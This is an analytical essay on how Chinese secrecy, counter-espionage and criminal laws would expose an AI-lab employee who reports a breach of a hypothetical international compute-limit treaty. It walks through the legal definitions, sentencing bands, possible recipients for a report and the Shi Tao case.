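# Chinese secrecy, counter-espionage and intelligence laws as barriers to insider reporting on AI

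## Why an AI agreement might rely on insiders, and the example used here

Chinese law controls what people may disclose about state affairs and what they must do for the security services. The main sources are the State Secrets Law, the Counter-Espionage Law, the National Intelligence Law and several articles of the Criminal Law. These laws matter for AI governance because researchers who design treaties on advanced AI often count on employees to report violations, and most of the leading developers are in China and the United States.

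An AI agreement would be a treaty limiting some AI development, such as training runs above a set amount of computing power. None exists, though several groups have published drafts. An insider report is information about a suspected violation from someone who learned of it through their work. Such reports would help with verification, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. For China, the question is whether someone who works in AI could make such a report, to whom, and at what legal risk.

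### What satellites and chip counts miss

A training run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to produce an AI model. The chips draw so much power and give off so much heat that outsiders can often find the building. Epoch AI, a research group, uses satellite images and permits to track 96 large AI data centers, more of them in the United States than anywhere else. Its entry *Huawei Horinger*, on a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, lists an estimated 170 megawatts of power for computing, a cost of $6.4 billion, and chips equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit of comparison. These figures don't show what the chips compute, and a forbidden training run and a permitted chatbot service could use the same building. Power readings can help to distinguish training from everyday use, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on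 AI*, consider them too coarse to be conclusive.

Smaller sites are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect only sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. Larger sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment, but a site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The estimate is based on a single open-source classifier, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below, so intelligence agencies may well do better. But it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. If an owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

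Satellites help less in enforcing a stricter limit, because a smaller site can break it. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training runs above a set total, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in real training. A thousand of them would together perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and pass 10²⁴ in about 29 days. To pass 10²⁷, a violator would need 100,000 chips for more than nine months, and a site that large is difficult to conceal.

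Chip counts have gaps. Epoch AI's data, as reported by Koopmanschap and Barten, link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million would still be unaccounted for. Smuggling makes chips in China especially hard to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, so an inspector working from sales records would start with a more than fivefold uncertainty about the smuggled stock.

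### What staff know

The people who run a training job know which chips it uses, how long it has been running and what the model is for. Baker and colleagues base their case for using staff on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. They counted the contributors named in the papers on three models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many others who might notice something, such as the people who build and maintain the data centers. Spreading the work over many small sites would still leave witnesses. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, estimates that such a network would have tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one.

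Insider reporting can also start early. Monitoring devices on or beside the chips might one day give firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect violators could get around them until much more research is done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates whistleblower programs as highly feasible within a year. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include whistleblower protections. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calls individuals with evidence "a key source of information".

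A state could counter insider reporting by restricting a secret project to a few vetted, monitored people. Automation makes this easier. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI, and thinks AI systems may do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Baker and colleagues answer that some people would remain, including managers and maintenance staff. That is probably right, but a government would also find the remaining researchers and managers the easiest to bind with secrecy duties.

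Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, discussed proposals from the late 1950s for citizens to report secret weapons work to an international authority. He thought this could work only if every member state wrote the right and duty to report into its own law, because otherwise a citizen who told an outside body about sensitive security matters would be committing a crime. He cited a 1958 poll in six democracies in which 84% of scientists and engineers, and 69% of everyone else, said they would report violations. He acknowledged the common view that such reporting would fail outside democracies, but replied that a dictatorship that joined the treaty would have to accept monitoring offices on its soil, and that a handful of genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. His reply assumes that the state would also change its secrecy laws. If it didn't, the person with the evidence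 would carry all the risk.

Inside information about Chinese AI sometimes gets out. AI Whistleblower Initiative's newsletter *INSIDE AI #16* covered a whistleblower's allegations about Huawei's Pangu model. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript that touches on the computing resources of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI laboratory. Neither leak concerned a treaty, so they are weak evidence about what staff would do if the state itself had something to hide.

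### Who the insiders are

Anyone in China who launches an AI tool that could significantly affect the public must register it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* uses this public register to survey the field. The register includes start-up laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Baichuan; internet companies such as Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance; hardware and technology firms such as Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime; and state laboratories, state-owned enterprises and government agencies. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile had three models on the register and China Telecom, also state-owned, had five. Most state-affiliated developers were working on infrastructure and applications rather than trying to match the best models, though Shanghai AI Lab and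 some universities were building general-purpose systems.

Two groups of insiders are harder to see in a register of tools for the public. The first is employees of chip makers, who might know of a large order that never appears in any declaration. Scher counts SMIC, China's largest contract chip manufacturer, among the handful of companies in the world that make cutting-edge chips, and notes that such firms can see much of what their customers design. The second is employees of military contractors and the armed forces' own institutes, whose systems don't have to be released to the public.

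"Private" is an imprecise term for Chinese AI companies. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of who owns the leading companies, describes the industry as controlled by founders, financed by big technology firms and in places funded by the state, often all at once. DeepSeek's founder holds 81.6% of its Chinese company. A laboratory can be private in that sense and still take a government contract, and its staff may not know which parts of their work are for that contract.

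### How Chinese legal rules rank

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the order of authority. The Constitution ranks highest, followed by laws, then the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, and then the rules of individual ministries. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, and its Standing Committee pass laws. Only the full Congress may enact the basic criminal laws, according to NPC Observer, a site that follows the legislature, but the Standing Committee may amend them in part. A law often states a duty in broad terms and leaves the detail to a regulation. If the law calls for a regulation, the responsible body has a year to write it. The Central Military Commission issues separate regulations for the armed forces.

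Interpretations complicate this order. The Standing Committee's interpretation of a law has the same force as the law itself. The Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the top prosecuting body, also issue general interpretations on how to apply laws in actual cases. The Legislation Law requires these to follow the purpose of the law they interpret but doesn't rank them. China Justice Observer's *How Many Laws Are There in China?* places them on the third level, beside State Council regulations. They can matter more to a defendant than their rank suggests, because they may determine what makes an offence serious and therefore how long the sentence is.

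Officials also steer companies without publishing anything. GuruFocus' *China's AI Gambit*, for example, reported that Beijing was advising Chinese firms to stay away from two Nvidia chips. Such guidance is outside the official hierarchy of laws and regulations, and an employee cannot look it up. A citizen who thinks a State Council regulation conflicts with a law may recommend that the Standing Committee's staff review it, but this process does not cover informal guidance such as a telephone call from a ministry.

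The Communist Party sits above the agencies and directs security work itself. The National Security Law of 2015 makes the Party's leadership of that work a matter of law, and the Party's Central National Security Commission, under Xi Jinping, sets the policy that ministries carry out. Courts and prosecutors also work under Party leadership, so someone with a complaint about a secret project has no domestic body to turn to that is independent of the leaders who may have approved the project.

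Penalties are either administrative or criminal. An agency such as the police can impose an administrative penalty without a trial. This can be a warning, a fine, the loss of a licence, or detention, normally for no more than 15 days. A criminal penalty requires prosecution and conviction in court, and can be years in prison or, for the most serious offences against state security, life imprisonment or death. Only a national law can create a crime. The same conduct may be an administrative violation when it is minor and a crime when it is serious. The state security organs (the Ministry of State Security and its local bureaus) can both impose administrative penalties and investigate crimes.

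### The engineer

Suppose China and the United States have both joined an AI agreement that forbids training runs above 10²⁵ operations. An engineer works at a private AI laboratory in mainland China. She is a Chinese citizen with an ordinary employment contract, and nobody has told her that her work involves state secrets. While repairing the software that assigns jobs to chips, she finds a job that has occupied the equivalent of 10,000 H100s for six weeks. The company has recorded it as a chatbot service for customers. She can see from the logs that it is a training run, and she calculates that it has used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, 50% over the limit.

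In variant A, the company is hiding the run from Beijing, perhaps to get ahead of a competitor. In variant B, the company is doing the run on Beijing's orders. She may be unable to tell which is true, because the logs and a manager's request to keep quiet would look the same in both.

The logs that prove the violation could also reveal how the laboratory trains its models and what hardware it has. Even a government that was keeping to the agreement might not want them to leave the country. An article in War on the Rocks, a security-policy publication, considers a similar agreement, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. It warns that each added measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information.

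She could take what she knows to six possible recipients:

1. Her employer, through a manager or a compliance office. In variant A these may be the people hiding the run. In variant B they are acting on orders.
2. A Chinese authority, such as the Cyberspace Administration, the police or a state security organ. In variant A the company has deceived it. In variant B it may answer to whoever ordered the run.
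3. An international inspectorate that the agreement has set up, whether its staff meet her in China or abroad.
4. A foreign government, for instance through an embassy or an intelligence service.
5. A journalist or a foreign researcher, who might publish the information or pass it on.
6. The public internet, where everyone else on the list could read it, including her employer and the police.

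## The 2024 State Secrets Law: what is secret and who is bound

The State Secrets Law is China's main statute on official secrecy. The legislature passed it in 1988 and has revised it twice, most recently on 27 February 2024. The current text, the NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), took effect on 1 May 2024. It defines state secrets, limits who may create them and regulates the people who handle them. The State Council's implementing regulations, *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), add more detail and took effect on 1 September. The engineer's legal risk depends heavily on whether the logs she has read contain a state secret.

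Article 5 gives every organisation and citizen a duty to keep state secrets, so it binds her even though she has never signed a secrecy pledge. Under Article 29, nobody may illegally copy, record or store a state secret, mention one in private conversation or letters, or send one over the internet without approved protection. Article 28 bans taking documents, drives or other carriers of secrets out of the country without permission. If the logs are secret, saving them to her own laptop could be a violation before she has chosen a recipient. The bans on copying and passing on secrets apply to everyone. *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, a briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the 2024 changes as mainly affecting government agencies and companies with access to state secrets, which is a fair description only of the new compliance work.

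Minor breaches lead to disciplinary action and the loss of any illegal profit. If official discipline doesn't apply to the offender, as is likely with a private employee, the secrecy authorities press the employer to deal with the matter. Serious breaches are crimes, and the Criminal Law sets the prison terms.

### The definition and the lists behind it

Article 2 defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, has been determined to be secret through legal procedures, and may be known only to a limited group for a limited time. The 2024 revision kept this definition (WilmerHale, *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, 2024). The requirement for legal procedures is the most useful to an insider, because it means that sensitivity alone does not make information a state secret.

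Article 13 lists the subjects that can be secret:

- major decisions on state affairs
- national defence and the armed forces
- diplomacy, including anything China has promised a foreign party to keep secret
- economic and social development
- science and technology
- state security work and criminal investigations
- anything else that the National Administration of State Secrets Protection (the secrecy administration) determines to be secret

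Communist Party matters also count as state secrets if they meet the same test, which is whether a leak might harm the country's security and interests in fields such as politics, the economy, defence or foreign affairs. A large training run could come under science and technology, the economy or defence. An AI agreement would also involve diplomacy, since evidence that China had broken a treaty would damage its foreign relations.

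These headings are too broad to settle a particular case. The details are in official lists, which the secrecy administration writes alone or with the ministry concerned; the Central Military Commission writes the military ones. Each entry names a secret matter and gives its level, how long it stays secret, who may know it and which tier of government produces it. The secrecy administration's classification rules, *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), require every classification decision to be based on these lists. But Article 15 of the law requires the lists to be published only "within a relevant range", so an engineer at a private company may be unable to check whether one mentions training runs, computing capacity or anything else in her logs.

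The same rules tell officials to classify as little and as precisely as they can. Some legislators feared excessive classification, and the committee responded by requiring that the lists be necessary and reasonable, according to a committee report reproduced in English in Geotechnopolit's *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* These provisions give officials a reason to hold back, but they don't give the engineer a right to see a list or challenge an entry.

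There are three levels of secrecy. English translations differ on what to call the lower two.

| Level | Expected damage from a leak | Longest normal period | Who may classify at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret (绝密) | Extremely serious | 30 years | Central and provincial bodies, and those they authorise |
| Secret (机密) | Serious | 20 years | The same, plus city-level bodies and those they authorise |
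| Confidential (秘密) | Some harm | 10 years | The same as for secret |

The periods can be longer if other rules provide for it, and a body can extend a period before it expires. Even a ten-year period would keep a confidential record of a training run secret long after the model was obsolete.

### Who can classify, and what staff should see

A private company cannot classify something as a state secret without written authorisation from a government body with the power to classify, and it may not pass that authority on. In special cases the secrecy administration or a provincial secrecy bureau can grant the authority directly. The police and the state security organs classify matters within their own work.

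Article 18 requires an organisation that carries out or handles something another body has classified to give the resulting material a matching classification, even if the organisation has no classification authority of its own. The implementing regulations apply this to material that repeats, summarises, combines or fills in the details of the original secret. So if a ministry had classified a plan to train a particular model, a laboratory's schedule for the training run might inherit the classification, even if the person who wrote it worked for a private company.

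Classification should leave a record. The employee handling a matter proposes a secrecy level, a time period and a list of people who may know, and a designated officer approves them. The organisation must then mark the documents, files or equipment. If it can't mark something, it must give written notice to the people entitled to know. It must also limit access to people who need the information for their work, naming them individually where possible.

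The engineer has seen no mark and received no notice, which is some evidence that the run is not a state secret. She also found it while repairing the ordinary scheduling software. Article 31 forbids storing or processing state secrets on ordinary information systems, so a classified run should have been on a separate, approved system with restricted access. Either nobody has classified the run, or the laboratory has broken the secrecy rules.

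The law has no provision that ends a matter's secrecy because a company handled it carelessly. Article 47 requires a citizen who discovers that a state secret has leaked, or may leak, to take immediate remedial action and report to the relevant body. In variant B, where the state ordered the run, the law could therefore require her to report the poor security.

Organisations are sometimes unsure whether a matter is secret. If it seems to meet the legal test but appears on no list, the regulations require the organisation to propose a classification level and apply the protection for that level, then refer the question upward within ten working days. The secrecy authorities have another ten working days to decide. If two bodies disagree about an existing classification, the higher of the proposed levels applies until there is a ruling. Only organisations can use these procedures, so an employee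 with doubts cannot ask for a ruling in her own name.

Article 36 also requires organisations to protect data that become a state secret when combined, even if the separate pieces were harmless. A log entry showing that one chip was busy on a Tuesday reveals very little, but six weeks of entries for 10,000 chips could reveal the site's capacity, the hardware's failure rate and the size of the model. Proof of an AI agreement violation would be this kind of compilation, because someone has to add up the entries to find the total amount of computing. An insider might believe she was sharing routine records, while an official could consider the compilation a state secret.

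### Finding out after the leak

Under Article 53, the body investigating a suspected leak of state secrets asks the secrecy administration or the provincial secrecy bureau whether the matter is a state secret and at what level. The implementing regulations allow 30 days for an answer, which can be extended by another 30, not counting time spent consulting experts. Investigators may also ask whether the material is intelligence, the broader category that matters when someone sends information abroad.

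This procedure makes sense for a court, which needs an expert opinion on what the defendant disclosed, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to report. She would learn the legal status of her information only after disclosing it, from the authorities investigating her.

It is also unclear whether the authorities could find that the unmarked logs were state secrets. Her lawyer would argue from Article 2 that a state secret requires a completed legal procedure. The regulations call for classification at the moment the secret arises, so there should be a record, and without one the logs were not secret when she shared them. The prosecution could reply that a finding under Article 53 doesn't depend on a mark or an earlier decision. Article 58 punishes organisations that fail to classify things they should have classified, which means the drafters expected some material to deserve secrecy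 without having been classified. Under the regulations, the secrecy authorities must decide by the secrecy laws and the official lists, and an unmarked log could match an entry on a list.

The defence's narrower reading of the definition is the better one. But neither text gives the employee a role in the identification procedure, and in variant B the authorities would be judging information about a project that the state had ordered. An employee who relied on the absence of a mark would risk the authorities rejecting that reading.

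### Staff in secret-related posts

The law puts much heavier duties on secret-related personnel, meaning people whose posts give them access to state secrets. Articles 43 to 46 divide them into core, important and general grades and regulate them from recruitment until after they leave.

Employers must vet candidates for secret-related posts before they start. Article 43 requires good political character and conduct as well as professional ability. The regulations oblige former employers, schools and local authorities to cooperate with the vetting, and the police or state security organs can help when asked. A candidate who fails cannot take the post. Those who pass receive secrecy training and sign a pledge, and the employer must periodically vet them again and regularly check how they carry out their duties.

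Foreign travel requires approval, which the authorities must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security or cause major loss to national interests. The regulations also require training before departure and a report on what happens abroad. Leaving a meeting with foreign inspectors out of that report would likely break another rule.

When someone leaves a secret-related post, the employer holds an exit interview, has them sign another pledge, takes back documents and devices, and closes their access to classified systems. It also sets the length of the post-employment secrecy period, which the law doesn't fix. Geotechnopolit, drawing on an explanation by the secrecy administration, reports that the length usually depends on the level of the secrets and the sensitivity of the post.

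During this period, Article 46 bars a former employee from taking jobs or leaving China "in violation of provisions", so a person could do either if the applicable rules allowed it. Camarena (2024), in *China Passes Revised Protecting State Secrets Law*, describes the restriction more broadly, saying that a former employee can neither work for any company nor leave China. The 2010 version restricted only employment during this period. The 2024 revision added a restriction on foreign travel and an explicit duty to go on protecting secrets after the period ends.

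That duty has no stated end date, though it should lapse for a particular secret once that secret is declassified. Global Times' *Former water resources technician prosecuted for retaining classified topographic maps* (2026) describes the case of a technician surnamed Huang, who worked at a water and hydropower design institute from 2008 to 2012 and had signed a confidentiality agreement. Eight years after he left, the authorities held him criminally responsible for failing to hand over classified maps on his personal hard drive. He was not an AI worker, and the secrecy administration's social media account publicised the case as a warning, so it isn't a guide to how often such prosecutions happen. But it does show that an insider who keeps evidence can still face legal risk years after leaving the job.

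In return, the law provides benefits or compensation to secret-related personnel when secrecy restricts their lawful rights. Neither the law nor the regulations make an exception to the pledge for someone who reports wrongdoing.

These travel and employment restrictions should not apply to the engineer, who as far as she knows is not in a secret-related post. A colleague on a classified project would know more about the violation, but would also have signed a pledge and could hardly claim to have misunderstood.

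### Work secrets

Article 64 adds a category below state secrets, called work secrets. These are matters that an organisation produces or obtains in performing its functions and whose leak would have some adverse effect. Organisations must protect them under separate management rules.

The definition of work secrets became looser as the bill moved through the legislature. NPC Observer's comparison shows that the October 2023 draft covered matters whose leak would hinder an organisation's normal functions or adversely affect national security or the public interest. The final article requires only that a leak would have "certain adverse effects", without specifying on what. It also drops the draft's instruction that organisations formally designate such matters as work secrets, leaving the procedure to the separate rules.

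Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, worries with good reason that officials will overuse the work-secret label. State secrets have levels, expiry dates and yearly review, but Article 64 sets none of these for work secrets. An official who wrongly classifies something as a state secret can face discipline if the consequences are serious, but neither the law nor the implementing regulations include a similar penalty for overusing the work-secret label. Since officials can be punished for letting a work secret out, those who are unsure are safer applying the label. Camarena goes further and argues that the vague definition lets the government investigate and detain anyone who leaks whatever it chooses to call a work secret.

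Geotechnopolit replies that the work-secrets category mainly binds government staff. The Civil Servant Law of 2005 already required officials to keep work secrets, and the United States has a comparable category, Controlled Unclassified Information, for sensitive but unclassified material. In its view, the legislature kept the wording general so that later rules could fill in the details. Geotechnopolit concedes that the term is ambiguous and warns against extending the duty to ordinary citizens and businesses. The 2023 Counter-Espionage Law had already come close to doing so by requiring everyone to keep any counter-espionage work secrets they know.

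The implementing regulations, which came out after both commentaries, mostly support the reply. They punish leaking a work secret only with disciplinary action, and only in serious cases, so they don't support Camarena's claim about detention. But work secrets are not purely a matter for officials, for two reasons. Article 7 defines the organisations the law regulates as state bodies and units that handle state secrets, and a private laboratory with a classified contract could be such a unit. The regulations also have central ministries write work-secret lists for their industries or fields. A list for the AI industry could cover information that laboratories exchange with regulators, such as computing figures or inspection results.

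Logs the engineer's company produced for its own business are probably not work secrets. A letter in which a ministry tells the company how to record the run might be one. That letter would also be the best evidence that the state had ordered the violation, and sending it abroad could expose her to the separate offence that covers intelligence.

### When a training run would be a state secret

Suppose first that the laboratory has no state contract, uses its own chips and is training a commercial model, which could be the engineer's situation in variant A. Nobody with classification authority has had any reason to classify the run, and it is most likely a trade secret. But the 2015 rules on science and technology secrecy, *科学技术保密规定*, cover secrets in scientific plans, projects and results, and extend to individuals as well as organisations. If officials later learned that a private run had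 produced an unusually powerful model, they might classify the results. Her report could bring the run to their attention.

A state contract can bring a laboratory's work under secrecy rules, but only the parts that involve state secrets. A city government that buys a chatbot to answer questions about parking permits does not make the chatbot a state secret. If the contract involves secrets, the government body must set a classification level, sign a confidentiality agreement with the laboratory and check that it can protect the information. The laboratory must have existed for at least a year, have no criminal record and have had no leak in the previous year, and its staff on the project must normally be Chinese citizens. Most people on such a project should know that it is secret, though an engineer might not if the company ran it alongside its commercial work.

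State-supplied computing is a less certain case. Nothing in the law makes a job secret because it uses a government-funded data center, and a start-up renting spare capacity there would probably be in the same position as one renting from Alibaba. But an official list of secrets could cover the data center's capacity or its other users, and the same logs might show both the start-up's run and someone else's classified job. Extracting only the harmless lines would be difficult, especially if the violation is visible only in the total.

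A military project would almost certainly be secret. A company doing weapons research or production must pass a secrecy review and obtain a licence. The regulations require closed premises for research and production of top-secret equipment. An insider report from such a project would carry the greatest legal risk of the four. It would also come from one of the places where there were few other sources of information for an AI agreement.

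Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows officials and companies treating AI work as potentially secret, but it does not show that the state has formally classified any training run. In 2025 Firstpost, citing The Information, reported that DeepSeek staff had handed in their passports to prevent disclosure of information that "could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets". The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* said it was unconfirmed whether the restrictions came from the company or the government. By May 2026 more private companies were asking employees for their passports, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The stated reason was that the employees' work could give them access to information that may be a state or commercial secret.

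Those justifications are vague about what is secret now. A company that knew its staff handled state secrets could put them in secret-related posts and apply the law's travel rules. An informal request instead suggests either that nobody has classified the work or that the authorities prefer not to say that it is classified.

Beijing may be moving towards clearer rules. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) relays a Reuters report that officials had discussed charging people who steal or leak proprietary AI technology under national security law. *Великая китайская нейростена. Пекин прячет от мира свои лучшие наработки в кибербезе* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a draft export catalogue of October 2026 would ban the export of core technology for AI trained on sensitive state data. An export ban would not classify that technology as a state secret, and the draft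 exempts technology that is already public. The possible national security charges are more worrying for an insider at a private laboratory, because they would cover proprietary technology, including much of what is now only a trade secret.

The lack of a known classified run is weak evidence that none exists, since the classification could itself be secret. It also means the engineer has no published case to compare with her own.

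### Disclosure that the law permits

Article 4 requires the disclosure of matters that must be public under laws or administrative regulations. The implementing regulations also forbid organisations to classify anything the law requires them to disclose. If a Chinese law obliged laboratories to publish the amount of computing used in every large training run, an official could not properly classify that figure to hide a violation.

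The protection applies only where such a disclosure rule exists. The regulations also forbid organisations to disclose information involving state secrets, and Article 35 requires them to review information for secrecy before release. A company facing a vague disclosure duty could argue that the details are secret and therefore fall outside it. Neither the law nor the implementing regulations contain a general ban on classifying information to conceal wrongdoing. Article 4 concerns official disclosure and doesn't authorise an employee to publish what her employer has wrongly withheld.

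Article 37 allows organisations, under state rules, to provide state secrets to recipients overseas or to bodies that overseas organisations have set up inside China. The 2010 law stated the approval requirement in the article itself, while the 2024 version refers to other rules. The implementing regulations require a review, a confidentiality agreement and supervision of how the recipient protects the information. An international inspectorate with an office in Beijing could in principle receive classified computing records this way, if China agreed.

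The organisation holding the secret and the authorities above it would decide whether to release the records. In variant B, they ordered or carried out the run, and Article 37 gives the engineer no right to hand over the records without their approval.

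## The crime of passing secrets or intelligence abroad

If the engineer gives her evidence to someone overseas without official approval, she would most likely be charged under Article 111 of the Criminal Law. It punishes anyone who steals, spies out, buys or illegally provides state secrets or intelligence for an overseas organisation, institution or individual. According to the official English text in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), the normal sentence is five to ten years in prison, rising to between ten years and life in especially serious cases. In relatively minor cases the maximum is five years, and a court may choose a lighter penalty such as short-term custody or the loss of political rights.

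Article 113 allows the death penalty for most crimes against national security, including this one, if they cause extremely serious harm or the circumstances are extremely grave. It also lets the court confiscate the offender's property.

### What prosecutors must prove

The engineer has the logs through her job, so prosecutors wouldn't need to show that she stole or bought anything, only that she provided them. Article 111 doesn't require payment, a request from the recipient or proof that anybody used the information. It does require the act to be illegal, which allows for transfers that the state has approved. An AI agreement could most easily protect insiders through this requirement, if China's own law declared certain reports lawful.

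The material must be a state secret or intelligence. Article 111 defines neither term, and the definition of intelligence comes from an interpretation that the Supreme People's Court issued in January 2001. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), a US government body that monitors Chinese law, reproduces the Chinese text with a partial translation in *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used*. Intelligence means matters that bear on national security and interests and that either are not yet public or should not be public under the relevant rules. No official has to classify them first. The definition could also cover information that has already leaked, if a rule required it to stay private.

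Logs showing that a Chinese laboratory had broken a treaty would be unpublished, and prosecutors could easily argue that the logs bear on China's interests. In variant A, where the company is deceiving Beijing, the insider's lawyer could reply that the report served those interests. The interpretation contains no test for weighing the two arguments.

The recipient must count as overseas (境外), but needn't be a government, a spy agency or an enemy. CECC's translation, "foreigner", is too narrow because the Chinese term also covers people and organisations in Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The handover can happen inside China. The implementing rules for the Counter-Espionage Law treat an overseas organisation's branches in China, and foreigners living there, as overseas. Those rules define the term for a different statute, but a court would probably give it the same meaning here. An inspectorate's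 office in Beijing would then be an overseas recipient, even if the Chinese government had invited it to open.

The last element is intent, which concerns what the defendant passes on and to whom. She doesn't have to want to harm China. Under Article 5 of the interpretation, the court convicts a person of supplying state secrets if she illegally supplied material overseas that had no secrecy mark but that she knew or should have known bore on national security and interests.

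Article 5 is best read as covering only real state secrets that lack a mark. This fits the statutory definition, which requires a classification procedure. Read literally, the article would turn any sensitive unmarked document into a state secret. That would leave almost nothing for the separate category of intelligence, which also consists of sensitive material that nobody has classified. But the text doesn't contain the narrower limit, and a prosecutor could cite it against an engineer whose logs carried no mark.

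The "should have known" test also means that her expertise could count against her. An inspector would want her calculation comparing the run with the treaty limit, but a prosecutor could use it to show that she understood why the logs mattered to the state.

The Court doesn't appear to have amended or replaced the interpretation. The interpretation still refers to article numbers in the 1988 State Secrets Law, which two revisions have since changed.

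### How the sentence follows from the classification

The interpretation ties each sentencing band to the level and number of the secrets.

| What the defendant supplied overseas | Prison term |
|---|---|
| A top-secret item; three or more items at the secret level; or anything that did other especially serious damage | 10 years to life |
| An item at the secret level; three or more confidential items; or anything that did other serious damage | 5 to 10 years |
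| One or two confidential items, or intelligence that did no serious damage | Up to 5 years |

A report that contained only intelligence would therefore normally fall in the lowest band. This offers the engineer only limited reassurance, because the damage clauses allow a court to move intelligence into either of the higher bands. If a report led other countries to accuse China of breaking a treaty, a Chinese court could see that as serious damage.

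Under Article 7 of the interpretation, courts consult the same secrecy authorities as investigators do about whether something is a state secret. The authorities' answer can determine both guilt and the minimum sentence, which leaves judges little to decide.

### Espionage, and disclosure without an overseas recipient

Article 110 punishes espionage, which it defines more narrowly than the Counter-Espionage Law does. It covers joining an espionage organisation, accepting a task from one or its agent, or pointing out a bombing target to an enemy. The sentence is ten years to life, or three to ten years if the circumstances are relatively minor. Prosecutors need not show that the defendant supplied a state secret, because accepting a task is enough. An Article 111 case could become an Article 110 case if the engineer met a foreign intelligence officer who asked for one more log file.

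She might not know whom she was dealing with. Under the same implementing rules, the Ministry of State Security confirms which bodies are espionage organisations and who their agents are, but there is no public list for her to check.

Article 398 covers disclosing state secrets when there is no overseas recipient. It applies mainly to state employees, who can commit the offence deliberately or by negligence, but its second paragraph extends it to everyone else. The circumstances must be serious, and the maximum sentence is three years in prison, or seven if they are especially serious. Article 398 doesn't mention intelligence, so an unclassified log that she gave to a Chinese journalist would fall outside it, though trade-secret law might still apply.

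Article 6 of the interpretation applies Article 111 to sending state secrets or intelligence online to a recipient overseas, and Article 398 to publishing state secrets on the internet if the circumstances are serious.

| Recipient | If the logs are a state secret | If they are only intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Employer or Chinese authority | Normally neither offence, if the recipient may know the secret | Neither offence |
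| International inspectorate | Article 111 | Article 111 |
| Foreign government | Article 111; Article 110 if she takes on a task for its spies | The same |
| Overseas journalist or researcher | Article 111 | Article 111 |
| Chinese journalist | Article 398, if serious | Neither offence |
| Public internet | Article 398, if serious | Unclear |

This result is perverse for an AI agreement, because a confidential report to trained inspectors, who could protect the laboratory's technical secrets, carries up to life in prison or even death, while posting the same secrets publicly carries at most seven years under Article 398. In practice, a prosecutor might argue that a post on a foreign website supplied the secrets to people overseas, which would bring it back under Article 111. The interpretation was presumably written with spies in mind, on the assumption that secret dealings with foreigners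 are worse than indiscretion.

Soldiers and other military staff face a separate offence for supplying military secrets overseas. The 1997 text posted by the Federation of American Scientists set the penalty at ten years to life in prison, or death. An amendment in force since 2021 lowered the minimum sentence to five years but kept the death penalty for serious cases.

### How courts have applied these articles

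Chinese courts typically don't publish information about state security cases, as AP's *China sentences an official to death for spying and leaking national secrets* (2026) notes. The known cases are those that friends of the accused, foreign governments or the security services made public. They show what kind of material has led to charges, but not how often prosecutors bring or drop such charges.

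The fullest record is the judgment against the journalist Shi Tao, in CECC's *Changsha Intermediate People's Court's Written Judgment* (2005). Shi ran the editorial department of a business newspaper in Changsha. On 20 April 2004, a deputy editor-in-chief read staff a summary of a notice from the central leadership on "stability work". He told them it was top secret and that they must not take notes, but Shi did. At 11:32 that night, Shi emailed his notes from his personal Yahoo account to the editor of a website in New York, who published them the same day under an alias.

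Yahoo's Hong Kong company supplied records that linked the email to the newspaper's office, and Shi's wife gave his notebook to state security officers. Shi had never held the document itself, but the secrecy administration compared his notes with it, found the contents essentially the same and declared them top secret. The prosecution also called four witnesses to show what he must have understood, and they agreed that a news worker given such a warning would take the document for a state secret.

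Shi admitted sending the notes but argued that his offence was not especially serious. The court ruled that sending a top-secret item automatically made it so. It accepted his lawyer's argument that the leak had done no particularly severe harm and that Shi had shown a good attitude, and sentenced him to ten years, the minimum for an especially serious offence. A Chinese court can go below the minimum only if there is a mitigating factor recognised by the Criminal Law or the Supreme People's Court approves.
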